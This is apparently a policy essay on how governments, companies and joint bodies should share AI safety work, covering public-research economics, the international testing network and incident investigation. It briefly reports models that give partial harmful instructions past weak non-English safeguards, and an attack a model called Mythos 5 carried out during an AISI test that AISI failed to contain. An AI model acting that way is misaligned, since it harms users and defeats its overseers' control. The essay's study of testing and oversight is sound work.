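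The experiment took three expert teams several weeks, and the maths problems were already too easy to reveal much about an advanced model. The teams learned a lot about how to run tests but almost nothing about whether the model was dangerous. Doing this once was sensible, but repeating it for every new model would waste time.

Using different test data can also help, because a model may have seen public test questions during training. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on questions it keeps out of their training data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it mainly measures performance. But a public institute could test for dangerous skills in the same way, and the result would be useful even if the model's developer had already run a similar test.

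### How much public money replaces company money

When public money replaces private spending, the research it adds is

added research = public spending × (1 − share displaced)

The Alignment Project's £27 million can serve as an example if we treat it all as government money, although companies and charities gave some of it. If the £27 million displaced no other spending, it would add £27 million of research. If it displaced other spending equal to 30 per cent of its value, it would add £18.9 million, and if it displaced an equal amount, it would add nothing. The displaced share can also be negative, because a public discovery may persuade companies to spend more of their own money.

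The American think tank ITIF (2020) reports an estimate that each dollar of government research brought in an extra 27 cents of private research, and puts most other estimates between 10 and 30 cents. At 27 per cent, £27 million of public money would produce about £34 million of research in total. ITIF was writing as an advocate, to rebut the claim that public research crowds out private research.

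Economists have been less sure. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of studies and called the findings "ambivalent". They also complained that researchers often did not specify the experiment they were trying to approximate. For example, a government may fund an industry because it is already growing, in which case public and private spending would rise together even if neither affected the other.

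Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, addressed this problem by studying defence research, because governments often change defence budgets for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. Using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms, they found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own by 5 to 6 per cent. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

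The value of that result in pounds depends on how much companies spend relative to the government. In an industry where both spend the same amount, it would mean 50p to 60p of private money for every extra public pound. If companies spend ten times as much as the government, it would mean £5 to £6. The calculation can't be done for AI safety because nobody has reliable figures for private spending on it.

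Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about research in universities and public institutes. They based their analysis on changes in American research budgets caused by the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that control spending. University-trained people helped companies innovate. But inventions from universities and public institutes replaced companies' own and reduced their internal research, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with the companies. Abstract knowledge had little or no effect on companies' research.

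Moretti and colleagues studied government money for research in an industry or firm, while Arora and colleagues studied science done outside companies. Most of the Alignment Project's work is of the second kind, so the less favourable findings of Arora and colleagues are probably the better guide.

Public money can also raise researchers' pay instead of producing more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of researchers grows slowly. Extra government spending may therefore raise the pay of the same people, including at companies that get no public money. He calculated that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. On those figures, a programme that seemed to add £27 million of research would add only £18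 million to £21 million.

AI may not follow any of these patterns. The studies treat all extra private research as a gain, but a company that reads a public paper on reliability might use it to build more capable models, which could make the safety problem harder. Because safety specialists are scarce, public funding could raise their pay by more than Goolsbee found. But AI agents can now do some of the work, so research may become limited less by the number of researchers and more by computing power. Start-ups have little reason to sell abstract theories of alignment, which removes one way that public science could displace company research.

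For now, the commercial value of the work is the best guide to how much company money a grant will displace. Grants to make chatbots more accurate could displace company money almost pound for pound. Grants for a mathematical theory of deception probably displace much less, because few companies would have paid for it.

### How governments already share the work

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

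The members have published three joint tests, starting with the one that exposed Singapore's scoring problem. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore tested two open models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models warned the user but still gave partial instructions for causing harm, which an institute testing only in English would have missed.

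The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led those on hacking skills. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the stronger of two agents behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of the fraud and privacy tasks, and the weaker one in about 23 per cent. Refusing or botching a harmless task also counted as a failure, so not every failure caused harm. The AI models that scored the agents disagreed with human judges in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient.

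The hacking tests are a good example of how to divide work. The British, Australian and EU teams first ran the same basic test to make sure their set-ups matched. Each team then changed a different setting, such as the randomness of the model's answers, its tools or the amount of text it could process. They learned which settings affected the score without each team having to test them all.

However, not every member runs the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the tests and built the analysis tools. Five other members ran at least some tests, but the records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, even though Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan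 staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring system.

This arrangement saves money, but nine institutes in one test do not provide nine independent checks. If Singapore runs the model and every country scores answers by Singapore's rules, a mistake in the rules can affect every result. Australia and Japan reduced this risk in the language exercise by running some tests separately.

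Sharing software saves work too. The hacking teams used Britain's Inspect and an American version of a public set of hacking problems, so nobody had to write either again. They also used HiBayES, a British statistical tool that estimates how much each setting changes the results. But a bug in software that everyone uses can skew everyone's results, so having two testing tools is probably worth the extra cost. The network's first exercise used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's testing software.

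The network seems to have moved from joint tests towards written guidance. By November 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, for outside evaluators. France's institute also published advice for evaluators with little money or time. It recommends that they first work out what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A government could use the same rule to decide whether to repeat a company's test. If no result would change what it does, it should spend the money elsewhere.

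Britain and the United States have a closer partnership. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, and that the American institute planned to work with AISI when it gave OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models. Joint feedback spares a company from answering two sets of similar questions. Despite the partnership, the United States stayed out of the network's third exercise, and the White House's request in September 2026 briefly put the two governments' tests in competition.

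In November 2026 Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street. With AISI's help, a small country could avoid building its own testing laboratory. The announcement does not specify who would pay, how AISI would choose between requests, or whether other countries would see results from unreleased models. A country that relied on AISI would also depend, as AISI does, on American companies and the American government.

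### Who should do what

The table gives a reasonable division of work based on who has the knowledge, who has the incentive and how much harm a missed flaw could do.

| Task | Who should lead | Who should check | Where two programmes make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a product | The company | An outside tester | Rarely, except for open models |
| Testing before release | The company for ordinary faults, a public institute for severe dangers | Each checks the other | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
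| Shared methods | A joint body | An institute with different tools | Important software and scoring systems |
| Long-range alignment theory | Outside researchers with public or charitable money | Other researchers | When the programmes back different ideas |
| Effects on society | Universities and public research bodies | Teams in other countries | When effects may vary by country or language |
| Incident investigation | An independent investigator | A separate outside body | When the investigator may share the blame |

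Companies should fix their own products, since an outsider would usually have to ask the company to install any repair. A company may block one jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness, but outside testers can check for this by attacking the repaired model in new ways, which is much cheaper than running a second repair programme. Open models are an exception, since the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Public research on protecting those copies would help everyone who uses them.

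There is more disagreement about who should test AI systems before release. Some people would leave it to companies and the private evaluators they invite, who may have better access than a government does. That could be enough for ordinary faults, which customers will also notice. It would work less well for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because private evaluators may lack secret information and a company can choose its evaluators. One public institute should therefore test for these dangers separately, with questions and methods the company did not supply.

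How many governments should do this is less clear. Each can argue that it has a duty to its own citizens, and Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 shows the risk of depending on another country. But ten full testing programmes would occupy a large share of the world's specialists for little extra safety. Two or three well-equipped institutes could run the full tests at the same time and share the results. Other governments could add tests that need their languages or knowledge of their infrastructure. This would work only if the institutes shared bad news promptly, including about companies from their own countries.

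Companies have a clear reason to neglect shared methods. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 corporate scientific publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that firms did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when their rivals used it. A good safety test is useful to every rival, so a joint body should develop it and the companies should help to pay.

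Joint bodies can also be slow or achieve little. The AI Consortium had about 280 members when NIST relaunched it in 2026, but the agency had published no record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. A joint programme should have to publish its methods and show that somebody uses them.

There is also a dispute about how uniform the methods should be. Burnham told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Common standards would save companies from meeting a different version of the same requirement in each country. But if every country has to use the same tests, companies will learn to pass them and every country will miss the same problems. A sensible compromise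 is to standardise how testers report their settings and results but let each institute choose some of its own tests.

Public funders and charities should lead on long-range alignment theory. Several programmes can work on the same broad problem without much waste, because nobody knows which approach will succeed. A government should still look at what others are funding before it spends anything, because Resolution already has $160 million from a charity and companies have the best AI systems for doing research. These are weaker reasons for a government to leave the field, because one donor's choices would then decide which ideas got a chance. If AISI should not be a research funder, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue, another public body could run the grants and ask AISI's staff to advise.

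Companies should not lead research on AI's effects on society, such as its influence on elections or jobs, because a bad result could hurt their sales. But they have the best records of how people use their products, so universities need their help. Governments may dislike the results too, especially before an election, which is a reason to let researchers outside government publish without a minister's approval. Similar studies in several countries are often worthwhile, because a chatbot that changes few minds in Britain might change many more in a country with fewer trusted newspapers.

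These researchers could still coordinate better. Finlay (2026) complained in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that major international reviews of AI safety had been "largely moving in isolation". She wants the institutes' network to work with the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members published their first assessment in July 2026. The panel could compare national studies and identify questions that several countries had already answered.

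When an AI system causes an incident, the company has to act first, because it can shut the system down. Someone else should lead the investigation into the cause, because the company has a reason to blame bad luck or a contractor, and its rivals need to know whether their own systems have the same fault. The company's engineers should still give evidence, since an outsider may not understand the logs without their help.

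Governments are moving in this direction, though they disagree about how far to go. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A few days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had already told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). National investigators can probably work faster and get evidence more easily, but only an international register would show similar accidents happening in different countries.

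A second investigation is worth the extra work when the first investigator was involved in the incident. AISI and Anthropic jointly reviewed the attack that Mythos 5 carried out during an AISI test. Between them they had the model, the logs and the expertise, but Anthropic had built the model and AISI had failed to contain it. A separate body could have drawn its own conclusions from the same evidence without delaying the repairs.
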